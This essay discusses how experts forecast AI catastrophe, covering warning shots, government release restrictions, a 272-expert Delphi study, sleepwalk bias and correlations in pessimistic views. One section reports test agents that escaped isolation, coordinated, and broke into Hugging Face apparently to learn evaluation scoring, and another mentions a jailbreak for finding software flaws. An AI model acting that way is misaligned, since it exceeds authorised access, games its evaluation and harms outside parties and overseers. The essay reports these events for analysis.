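The same wave included a question about one possible government response, restricting the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would do this by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension did not count as a restriction on first release because Anthropic had already released both models. Some panelists doubted that governments would restrict releases soon, since companies were already holding models back voluntarily. Asking how likely a restriction would be with and without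 an earlier harm event would more directly measure how much panelists expect governments to react to such an event.

### Soares's case against relying on warning shots

Nate Soares, one of Carlsmith's most pessimistic reviewers, thinks the response to a warning shot would be weak. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a practice run. In early 2021, Soares urged people in the effective altruism movement to get governments to act sensibly on biological risks. One test was whether they could get a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous or more transmissible to study them. Soares says they achieved "approximately nothing", even after a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people.

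Soares thinks AI should be much harder to restrict than gain-of-function research. Only a few researchers have a strong interest in continuing gain-of-function work, and much of their funding comes from governments. Companies stand to make enormous profits from AI, and the argument that it will cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Anyone who expects governments to behave sensibly after an AI warning shot therefore needs to explain why good advice would be so much more effective than it was after COVID.

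In the invented example, fully accepting this argument would double the forecast of catastrophe after a warning shot, from 19% to 38%, without changing any belief about AI itself.

The most direct reply in the comments on the post is that COVID is only one case. The commenter listed others in which governments had acted strongly, sometimes before any harm occurred: the September 11 attacks, the Y2K bug, the tracking of asteroids, and the Nunn-Lugar program, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The commenter thought governments were more likely to respond when the harm is sudden and threatens decision-makers personally, and when workable policies and influential advisers are already available. An AI disaster might meet these conditions better than COVID did.

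A defender of Soares answered that governments would have to handle AI better than they have ever handled anything. The same person quoted Yudkowsky's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, which are easier to control because they need scarce materials and don't make their owners rich. According to another quoted reply, governments are so large and varied that they may handle one problem well after failing at an easier one, and there is perhaps a 10% chance that they behave sensibly on AI. If we can expect only a 10% chance of a response that halves the risk, the example's forecast after a warning shot is about 36%, close to Soares's 38%.

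The list of past successes is good evidence that governments sometimes react, but weaker evidence that they would react usefully. The commenter described some of the examples as strong rather than sensible, and if a government reacted to a warning shot by racing to build more powerful AI, the forecast could rise above 38%.

Another reply was that AI companies might slow down without any new law, which could give safety researchers another couple of years. A commenter with experience of institutional reform said that campaigners expect major legislation to take six to ten years, with many failures on the way. For example, the law that lets US Medicare negotiate drug prices followed an eight-year campaign that cost $100 million. On that view, Soares had given up on pandemic policy too early.

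But if reform takes that long, the value of a warning shot depends on timelines. A warning shot in 2026 could lead to good laws well before AGI if AGI arrives in 2050, but probably not if it arrives in 2029. Forecasters with short timelines should therefore expect less from the response, unless governments can act much faster than usual.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that an event changes the minds only of people who are prepared for it. Its author says ChatGPT's arrival was a personal warning shot, but only after years of thinking about what such a system would mean. Several earlier shots had no effect, the author says, because even experts disagreed about what was happening. If this is right, the response to a warning shot depends heavily on work that people do beforehand.

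### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reports that OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

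*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The incident is worrying evidence about alignment, because hundreds of agents did serious, unauthorized things in pursuit of a test score. It is also evidence against the idea that dangerous systems will stay hidden until it is too late, because Hugging Face's own AI-based monitoring detected the attack.

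Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a technical report that OpenAI released in late August. The company had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were getting out of their test environments, and the agents had also reached other outside systems. This fits the argument that people often fail to recognize a warning shot. OpenAI was better placed than anyone to understand the early signs, but it didn't take them seriously until there was a break-in at another company.

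The responses so far have been limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access credentials and check their accounts for unusual activity. OpenAI published an account of what had gone wrong. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit could make every AI developer more careful, but these responses are far from the international coordination that Soares thought a warning shot would fail to produce. Four months is too short to test that claim, since such reforms usually take years.

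The developer called the incident a warning shot, but that does not settle either forecasting question, because each has its own definition. The incident falls well short of LEAP's harm event, with no reported deaths and nothing close to $100 billion in reported damage. It comes closer to the power-seeking event in the conditional-trees study, which lists hacking among the relevant behaviors. But that question also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the AI, and the AI must have cost over $5 million.

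It is harder to say whether the break-in changed anyone's estimate of catastrophe. LEAP's ninth wave closed on June 10 and its tenth on July 7, both before OpenAI's announcement. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast extinction from AI, four of the study's indicator events, and the chance of extinction if each event does or doesn't happen. Those forecasts could show a change, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of them before and after July. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors gave shorter timelines in the autumn, but they did so after METR's assessment of Anthropic, so the change can't be attributed to the break-in.

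Even a forecast tracked over time would be hard to interpret if it stayed nearly flat after a warning shot, because opposing effects could cancel out. In the invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 18.4% before anyone knows whether there will be a warning shot and 19% after one occurs. The evidence from the shot alone raises the estimate to 38%, but the expected response lowers it again.

Forecasters could separate the two effects by stating in advance what they would believe after a warning shot that drew a strong response and after one that people ignored. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a similar check for their study, in which researchers could ask participants for new estimates as the 2030 questions resolve and compare them with the estimates participants had predicted they would give. The response to a warning shot takes longer to observe than the shot itself, so the largest change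 in a forecast may come months later.

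## A 272-expert study that fixes society's response in advance

Experts can avoid guessing how society will respond to dangerous AI by estimating the risk separately for each response. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the risks both with and without a new effort by governments and companies to reduce them.

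The researchers, based at the University of Queensland and the research group MIT FutureTech, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

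The 24 risks range from discrimination and fraud to AI systems pursuing unintended goals. For each one, experts divided 100% among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm as serious as a worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this for two scenarios:

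- **Business as usual:** organizations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures aimed at AI risks.
- **Pragmatic mitigations:** they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address those risks.

Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, it was above 10% for only five risks, but still at least 5% for all 24.

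| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%. Misalignment fell about one percentage point short of 10%, so the count of five depends on small differences. Saeri and colleagues treat 10% as a reference level, not an objective threshold.

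These catastrophes could be far smaller than the ones in LEAP's main question, which had to kill a tenth of humanity. A $100 billion loss would qualify, as it would for LEAP's "harm event". LEAP's experts put the chance of a harm event by 2031 at only about 16%, even though 50 deaths would also count. The Delphi panel gave a higher figure for dangerous capabilities alone. That may be partly because it could count gradual and intangible harms, and partly because the panelists were AI risk specialists, some of whom had volunteered, each rating their own field.

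### Why the 24 figures can't be added

Eighteen risks of at least 10% can't be added to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the total would be at least 180%. If each risk were exactly 10% and all were independent, the chance would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%, but these risks are not independent.

Some of these risks overlap by definition, since an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Others may share a cause, such as a race between developers that makes several kinds of accident more likely. If the less likely catastrophes happened only when the most likely one did, the chance of at least one would be just 21.5%.

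This extends the "either failure suffices" row of the two-failure table to 24 failures, so positive correlation lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe. The study doesn't show where between 21.5% and 100% that chance lies, because nobody asked the experts to estimate it. MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), also warns against combining the figures.

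### What the two scenarios leave out

Fixing the response removes one source of disagreement. On AI Impacts' HLMI question, two researchers with the same beliefs about AI could give different answers because one expected strict regulation and the other expected none. In the Delphi study, they should give the same answers in each scenario. The gap between the scenarios also roughly indicates how much risk the experts think a moderate effort would remove, which is a little under half for dangerous capabilities.

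Fixing society's response in advance works only if the experts have the same response in mind. Saeri and colleagues kept the definition of pragmatic mitigations short because a figure such as a percentage of GDP might have anchored people on a number with no clear practical meaning. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. For example, one might have pictured voluntary safety tests and another a licensing system with inspectors.

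The study also had no question about how likely each scenario is, and a forecaster needs those probabilities to average the two risks. For dangerous capabilities, a 30% chance of mitigations gives an overall risk of about 19%, and a 70% chance gives about 15%.

Even this average can mislead someone who splits the future into cases, such as early and late arrival of AI, and assumes the same chance of a response in each. That chance depends on how much danger people can see. Hard alignment might cause public failures that frighten governments into acting, or hidden ones that provoke no response. The chance also depends on time, because laws, inspectors and safety techniques can take years to develop. Early arrival may make the danger more obvious but leave less time to act.

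In a hypothetical example, powerful AI is equally likely to arrive early or late. Without a response from society, the risk of catastrophe is 40% if AI arrives early and 4% if it arrives late. A response halves the risk in either case, and the overall probability of a response is always 50%.

| | Chance of response if early | Chance of response if late | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link | 50% | 50% | 16.5% |
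| Visible danger matters more | 80% | 20% | 13.8% |
| Lack of time matters more | 20% | 80% | 19.2% |

A forecaster who ignored the link between risk and response would get 16.5% in every case. That is too high if society responds mainly in the high-risk worlds, and too low if it has too little time to respond in them. The link matters more when the response is more effective. If the response removed 90% of the risk instead of half, the total would be 12.1% with no link, 7.2% if society responded mainly in the high-risk worlds, and 17.0% if it had too little time in them.

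The time available could also affect how well a response works. A government with six months might only be able to impose bans, while one with ten years could train inspectors and find out which rules help.

### Sleepwalk bias

Stefan Schubert named sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underestimate how far people will act on warnings, in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, forecasts of resource shortages, and the Y2K bug. Schubert argues that most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

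Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will stop it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning is what the speaker thinks will happen unless somebody acts. In the terms used here, a warning is a probability conditional on nobody acting, and anyone who reads it as the total probability ignores the chance that somebody will.

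People may have a reason to blur the difference between a conditional forecast and a flat prediction. Listeners who hear that disaster will follow "if no action is taken" can assume that somebody will act, so a flat prediction is more alarming.

The business-as-usual figures are warnings, because they assume that nobody adds any safeguards before late 2030, whatever goes wrong in the meantime. MIT Sloan states this assumption in its press release but doesn't repeat it when quoting study co-author Neil Thompson, who says that experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe "across so many areas". A reader who saw only the quotation would probably take the 10% as a prediction.

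A published forecast can also change the risk it describes. Suppose governments will cut a 40% risk to 10% only if a trusted forecaster puts the risk above 25%. A forecast of 40% makes the true risk 10%, and a forecast of 10% leaves it at 40%, so no single figure can be right. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends making more conditional predictions. In this example, the forecaster could correctly say "40% if governments do nothing and 10% if they act". The Delphi study uses this conditional form.

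The evidence for sleepwalk bias is mostly a list of examples, and commenters on Schubert's essay offered counterexamples. Diplomats failed to prevent the First World War despite having more than a month to do so, and the crew of the Titanic failed to fill the lifeboats despite having over two and a half hours. Schubert replied that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disasters, but less often than others expect.

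Testing that claim would require a representative sample of past warnings, which another commenter thought would be hard to gather. Classifying the warnings is also difficult. The economist Thomas Malthus often appears on lists of failed prophets, but one commenter argued that he had only said what would happen if population grew without limit. Counting that as a failed prediction would repeat the confusion Schubert describes.

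Schubert also lists conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster arrives too fast for people to react.
- People can't easily see it coming.
- More immediate concerns crowd it out, especially among voters.
- Conflict or free-riding gets in the way of a solution.
- The problem is technically harder than it first seemed.

AGI could meet all five, and Schubert names it as a possible example of the second. Schubert also guesses that forecasters don't distinguish enough between problems where sleepwalking is plausible and those where it isn't. If so, they could be too pessimistic about disasters in general and still too optimistic about AI.

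### The case that competition and speed will blunt the response

A developer that slows down to make its systems safer bears all the lost business itself, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. Peter Slattery, another of the study's authors, says in the press release that competition gives labs and governments limited incentives to slow down. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adds that one country's rules might not protect the world if other countries don't adopt them.

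The experts held general-purpose AI developers and governments most responsible for reducing the risks. Saeri and colleagues also describe how competition can undermine both safeguards, by penalizing careful developers and tempting developers to press governments for weaker rules. Both could therefore fail together when competition is most intense, and a forecaster who multiplied their separate chances of failure would underestimate the risk.

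The study's figures seem more hopeful. Of the five risks in the table, competitive dynamics falls by the largest proportion, from 16.6% to 7%. But the experts had to assume that governments and companies would make an effort, which is more likely in worlds where competition is already mild. Some of the fall may therefore reflect milder competition in those worlds rather than the effect of the mitigations. Saeri and colleagues offer other explanations for the large falls. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, people may already be working on them, or high figures may have more room to drop.

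Companies' behavior in late 2026 counts against the strongest version of this argument. Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI canceled the release of its Astra 6.1 model in September after internal tests. Two days later, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In November, Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer.

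All three companies gave up some commercial advantage. But these decisions concern releases, and a company can keep training stronger systems while it holds one back. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic also urged the federal government to arrange pauses in training, which suggests the company didn't think voluntary restraint was enough.

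### A government restriction that didn't count

LEAP's question was about a much more specific response, governments restricting a model's first public release. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 50%.

Some panelists expected a restriction soon because of the same voluntary restraint that made others doubt one would come. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who expected a restriction took Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough to justify government action. They also pointed to powers that the EU's AI Act would give regulators from August 2026.

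Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and offered Mythos 5, a version without the same safeguards, only to trusted organizations. On June 12, the US government suspended access to both models for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from non-citizens, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the suspension the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

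The government was reportedly worried about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that let users search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and said other public models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on June 30, after Anthropic built a system to block such attempts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

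The directive was a binding government order, issued on security grounds, that cut off all users of a leading model for more than two weeks. LEAP's question excluded it only because Fable 5 had already been public for three days. Mythos 5 is a less clear case because Anthropic had never offered it to the general public.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came closer to meeting the definition. In late June, before any public release, the company limited access to a small group of partners at the government's request. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described this as voluntary. Tom's Hardware reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn against a public release without prior approval.

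In July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch, but a White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The official cited a June 2 executive order that rules out mandatory licensing of new models. Yet Lutnick had said that the government worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

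| | Who decided | Before first public release? | Could the company refuse? | LEAP's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | US government | No | No | Doesn't count |
| GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI, at the government's request | Yes | Disputed | Unclear |
| Astra 6.1, September | OpenAI | Yes | No government order | Doesn't count |

The institute said it would watch the news about GPT-5.6 to see whether government action met its criteria. The answer could depend on whether a request from an official who can impose export controls amounts to an order.

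Forecasts vary with the wording of the question. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 10% chance that the US government would have formal veto power over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028, and a 25% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would require safety checks by January 2029. The June directive shows that a government can take a model off the market without formal veto power, so a forecaster could have been right to doubt that the government would gain a veto and still been surprised by the directive.

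The directive is also evidence of how quickly governments can respond. It came three days after Fable 5's release, whereas major legislation can take years. Officials acted this fast by using existing powers, and the result was crude. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law. If timelines are short, governments may therefore have time to respond but not enough to design a good response.

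Even a well-designed restriction on releases would miss some dangers. It wouldn't have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents responsible were in OpenAI's own tests.

LEAP's definition is narrow enough to judge most cases by, but it leaves out responses that matter. The Delphi study's "pragmatic mitigations" could include almost any response, but nobody could say for certain whether they had happened. An estimate from one study therefore can't fill a gap in the other. Using LEAP's 50% as the probability of pragmatic mitigations would put the risk from dangerous capabilities at about 17%, but a single restricted release is not the broad effort the Delphi experts had to imagine. A restriction in 2030 would also come too late to reduce the risk in earlier years.

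## Do pessimistic answers go together?

People who expect AGI soon often also expect a fast takeoff, hard alignment and a weak response from society. They may have good reasons to hold these beliefs together, or they may simply be pessimistic about AI and let that shape every answer. Jeffrey Heninger described the second possibility in *Against a general factor of doom*, which AI Impacts published in November 2022. If Heninger is right, anyone who builds these correlations into a risk estimate is mistaking people's general pessimism for evidence about AI.

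### From geoengineering to AI

Heninger started from a 2019 survey of climate experts about geoengineering, which includes deliberately cooling the planet. Experts who expected severe global damage and had little confidence in current efforts to limit climate change were more opposed to geoengineering than their optimistic colleagues. Heninger thought this seemed backwards, since people who think the current plan is failing should be more willing to consider another. Heninger guessed that the experts first form an overall sense of how bad climate change is, then use it to answer questions about damage, mitigation and geoengineering.

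The survey is weak evidence for this. Experts can oppose geoengineering without predicting that it would fail, and one commenter on LessWrong suggested that experts who favor emission cuts see it as a competing approach. Experts who expected severe damage in their own countries also supported geoengineering more. If pessimism alone explained the answers, they should have opposed it more.

Heninger compares the general factor to the halo effect, in which one good or bad impression of a person or brand spreads to beliefs about its other qualities. Someone convinced that alignment is hard might become readier to believe that governments are incompetent, without learning anything about governments. The people Heninger has in mind have detailed arguments for their beliefs, but Heninger finds the overall pattern suspicious. Heninger lists nine questions about AI, including how soon AGI will arrive,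 how hard it is to teach an AI values, and how hard it is to enforce rules on AI research. With a pessimistic and an optimistic answer to each, there are 512 possible combinations. Many of them describe plausible futures, so it would be surprising if most people's answers were nearly all pessimistic or nearly all optimistic.

For AI, Heninger's only evidence that people do this was a vague impression and a chart of opinions on two questions, which was labelled as out of date and full of errors. Heninger also checked three pairs of questions in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, one of which compared the risk of extinction from losing control of AI with the chance of HLMI within ten years. None of the pairs looked correlated, but Heninger published no coefficients. Only 162 people had answered that extinction question, and a weak correlation is hard to see by eye in a sample of that size. The respondents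 were machine learning researchers, while Heninger's suspicion was about people who work on AI safety.

### What one picture of AI can explain

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that timelines, takeoff speed and risk *should* be heavily correlated, since short timelines and fast takeoff both leave less time to prevent a catastrophe. He was surprised that people's answers didn't seem more correlated.

Many of these beliefs could come from a single picture of AI, the one in which current research leads to AGI by default and with little warning. But the commenter who described it listed four other beliefs that tend to accompany this picture without following from it:

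- Warning shots will not improve anyone's behavior at all.
- Somebody will pour resources into building AGI even if others make a serious effort to prevent it.
- Narrow AI, which handles only particular tasks, makes no strategic difference.
- Computing power will keep getting cheaper at about the current rate.

A sudden arrival might mean no warning shots, or no time to act on them, but it is no reason to think that people would ignore one that came early enough. The commenter also considered the possibility that institutions and civilizations are as hard to align as AI. That would explain part of the list, though it has little to do with the price of computing power. Kokotajlo largely agreed that the four beliefs should be only mildly correlated with views on timelines and takeoff, and wanted somebody to measure the actual correlation.

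One pessimist in the thread answered all nine of Heninger's questions. They put the chance of extinction above 90% if nobody solves alignment, and expected AGI soon, probably with a fast takeoff. But they also thought that teaching an AI values would not be hard, that designing good rules for AI research would be relatively easy, and that simple alignment failures would come before catastrophic ones. This mix of answers looks more like reasoning from a model of AI than uniform gloom, although one volunteer can't represent the other pessimists.

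### The 2026 summit survey

A survey of people who work on existential risk provides one of the correlations that Heninger lacked. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting. In February 2026, the organizers asked attendees for their estimates before the event. They published results for the 59 who agreed to share their answers.

Respondents estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, not just AI. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The median date by which they gave AGI a 50% chance was 2033, with AGI defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk (the correlation between AGI date and risk estimate was −0.25).

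A straight-line relationship with AGI dates accounts for about 6% of the variance in risk estimates (the square of the correlation). The risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points, and among people who gave the same AGI date it would still be about 23.4 points.

With 59 people, the correlation itself is also uncertain. A standard way to get a rough 95% interval is to convert the correlation r to a scale on which sampling error is close to a bell curve:

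z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

Here z is −0.255 and the standard error is 0.134, so the interval for z runs from −0.52 to 0.01. Converted back, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.48 to 0.01. The survey is therefore compatible with a fairly strong link and, just barely, with none. (The formula also assumes a random sample, which this was not.)

The correlation across people can be weak even if each of them thinks the date matters. Half of the AGI dates fell between 2031 and 2036, which suggests a standard deviation of about four years. In Lifland's 2022 poll, the median risk fell by a little over one percentage point for each year that AGI arrived later. If every attendee thought risk fell by 1.2 points a year, and their other reasons for worry were unrelated to their timelines, dates would contribute a standard deviation of only 4.8 points to risk estimates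 whose overall standard deviation is 24.2. The correlation would then be −0.2. Kokotajlo could therefore be right that less time means more danger, even though the correlation is much weaker than he expected.

Differences in how people read the questions would weaken the correlation further. One respondent wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment was much more likely, but not necessarily bad.

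### What selection does to the correlation

People who choose to attend an event about AI risk can have very different views on it from everyone else. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two years earlier, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in another survey agreed with the same statement.

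Selection could have hidden a stronger correlation at the summit. Suppose 75% of people who expect AGI early think the risk is high, compared with 25% of those who expect it late. Now suppose everyone attends a meeting except people who expect AGI late *and* think the risk is low, since they have the least reason to come. Among those who attend, 75% of the early group and 100% of the late group think the risk is high, so the correlation is reversed. Real selection is less extreme, but a commenter on the results noted that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety.

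Selection can also create a correlation. If a meeting brings together a close-knit group with short timelines and high risk estimates, and some outsiders with neither, the two beliefs will be correlated across all the guests even if they are unrelated within each group. One critic described the guests as heavily selected for agreement with a cluster of ideas that makes up perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The critic also complained that the organizers invited people partly for their views, gave them memos by central figures in the cluster, polled them and then presented the results as what leaders in the field believe.

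An organizer agreed that the event selected for people focused on existential risk, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic suggested. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and many people had probably completed the survey before reading them or seeing the full agenda. The organizer mainly concluded that leaders in the field hold a wide range of views. The risk estimates range from 5% to 95%, which counts against simple conformity. But the organizer's replies were mostly about the survey's results on priorities, and answers that vary widely can still be correlated in a misleading way.

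A second critic named five groups that the invitations might underrepresent, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee thought about half of the groups were decently represented.

### Other groups of forecasters

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the risks of several kinds of catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological threats and nuclear weapons, and the correlations across topics were high.

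This is better evidence for a general attitude than the summit's correlation is, because the arguments about AI timelines and alignment have no bearing on nuclear war. But there are other possible explanations. Someone who thinks governments handle dangerous technology badly has a reason to worry about all three. People also differ in how they use very small probabilities, so one forecaster might write 1% wherever another writes 0.001%.

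Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. If general pessimism shaped every answer, it should have affected the short-range forecasts too. Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they can't soon be proven wrong. The pattern is also consistent with expecting AGI to arrive with little warning, since people who expect that would forecast few unusual events beforehand.

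The tournament also offers some evidence about timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while superforecasters gave 1%. The experts were also more worried about extinction from AI. However, this compares two groups that differ in much more than their timelines.

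A survey after the tournament makes it possible to check how much of the gap in risk comes from different views of *whether* AGI will arrive by 2070. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these medians for the people who answered it:

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts divided by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI, by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
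| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Even assuming that AGI arrives by 2070, the experts' extinction estimate for 2100 is still six times as high as the superforecasters', which suggests that the groups disagree about more than whether AGI will arrive by then. Timelines may still explain some of the gap, because superforecasters might expect AGI in the 2060s and experts in the 2040s. That could help explain why the gap is much smaller for 2200. The comparison is rough because only about 20 experts answered and the conditional questions didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction.

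Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of beliefs. One includes the beliefs that AI is a controllable tool, that it will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The other includes the beliefs that AI is an agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

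An obvious argument connects the beliefs in each cluster. For example, if AI will never have goals, it won't resist being turned off, and there is less to fear. We would therefore expect people reasoning about AI to form these clusters even without a general mood of optimism or pessimism. Field's survey can't show whether forecast dates correlate with risk estimates, because Field asked when people thought we *should* build AGI. Field also asked whether existing methods can produce AGI, which is closer to a belief about timelines. On a five-point scale, AI safety researchers averaged 3.57 and academics 2.40, so the more worried group was also more inclined to think today's methods are enough, though there were only about ten safety researchers.

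Field also asked whether some AIs, now or in the future, might have welfare that people should care about. The answers were almost uncorrelated with the other beliefs, which suggests that the two clusters don't extend to every question about AI. This question is only a weak test of general pessimism, though, because neither answer is clearly the pessimistic one.

### Questions that could tell gloom from reasoning

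Heninger suggested asking climate experts questions with no obvious connection, such as how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with 1°C of warming and how many people a 50-centimeter rise in sea level would displace. Both questions include a fixed amount of warming or sea level rise, so an expert's view of how much warming is coming shouldn't affect the answers. If the same people gave the gloomiest answers to both, general pessimism would be a likely reason.

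A survey about AI could use the same method. It could ask about timelines and risk, and then about the future price of computing power or the size of the next pandemic. The answers to the unrelated questions would give a baseline for how much pessimism spreads. Suppose that early AGI dates and high risk estimates have a correlation of 0.25, and that each has a correlation of 0.3 with pessimism on the unrelated questions. The correlation between dates and risk, holding that pessimism fixed, is:

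(0.25 − 0.3 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.18

Most of the link would remain, but if the two correlations with unrelated pessimism were 0.5 instead, none of it would. The survey would need several unrelated questions, because any single answer is a poor measure of a person's general attitude. It would also need about 120 people, twice as many as the summit survey had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 at all.

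Questions about AI's benefits would be even more useful. People who fear AI because they think it will soon be extremely capable should expect large gains in health and wealth if humans keep control of it, while people who are merely gloomy should expect disappointing gains. LEAP has already asked its panelists about catastrophe and about life expectancy under rapid progress, so the institute could compare each person's answers. It would have to ask panelists to assume no catastrophe when they forecast life expectancy, because a high risk of catastrophe could otherwise lower the forecast.

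Heninger advises answering each question independently and then combining the answers into possible futures. This is a good way to avoid the halo effect if it means judging each question on its own evidence. But people who combine the answers as though they were statistically independent would also ignore the real links between them.

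## Two groups of forecasters with opposed views of AI

A long discussion between well-informed opponents should help show which beliefs about AI they really disagree on, whether those beliefs are correlated because of one general attitude or because of reasoning. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute arranged one between 11 people who were worried about AI catastrophe and 11 who thought it very unlikely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls this an adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds.

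The skeptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them, and the organizers expected each to put the risk above 10%.

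The study defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than most. It counted only extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live permanently under AI control would not count.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Skeptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
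| Existential catastrophe from AI, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years | 1% | 32% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, mainly for reasons other than the debate, and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited how governments and the public reacted to AI that spring, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to a form of AI takeover that the definition of catastrophe did not cover.

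The groups stayed far apart even though the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Opponents in other fields often fail to agree too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations, about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

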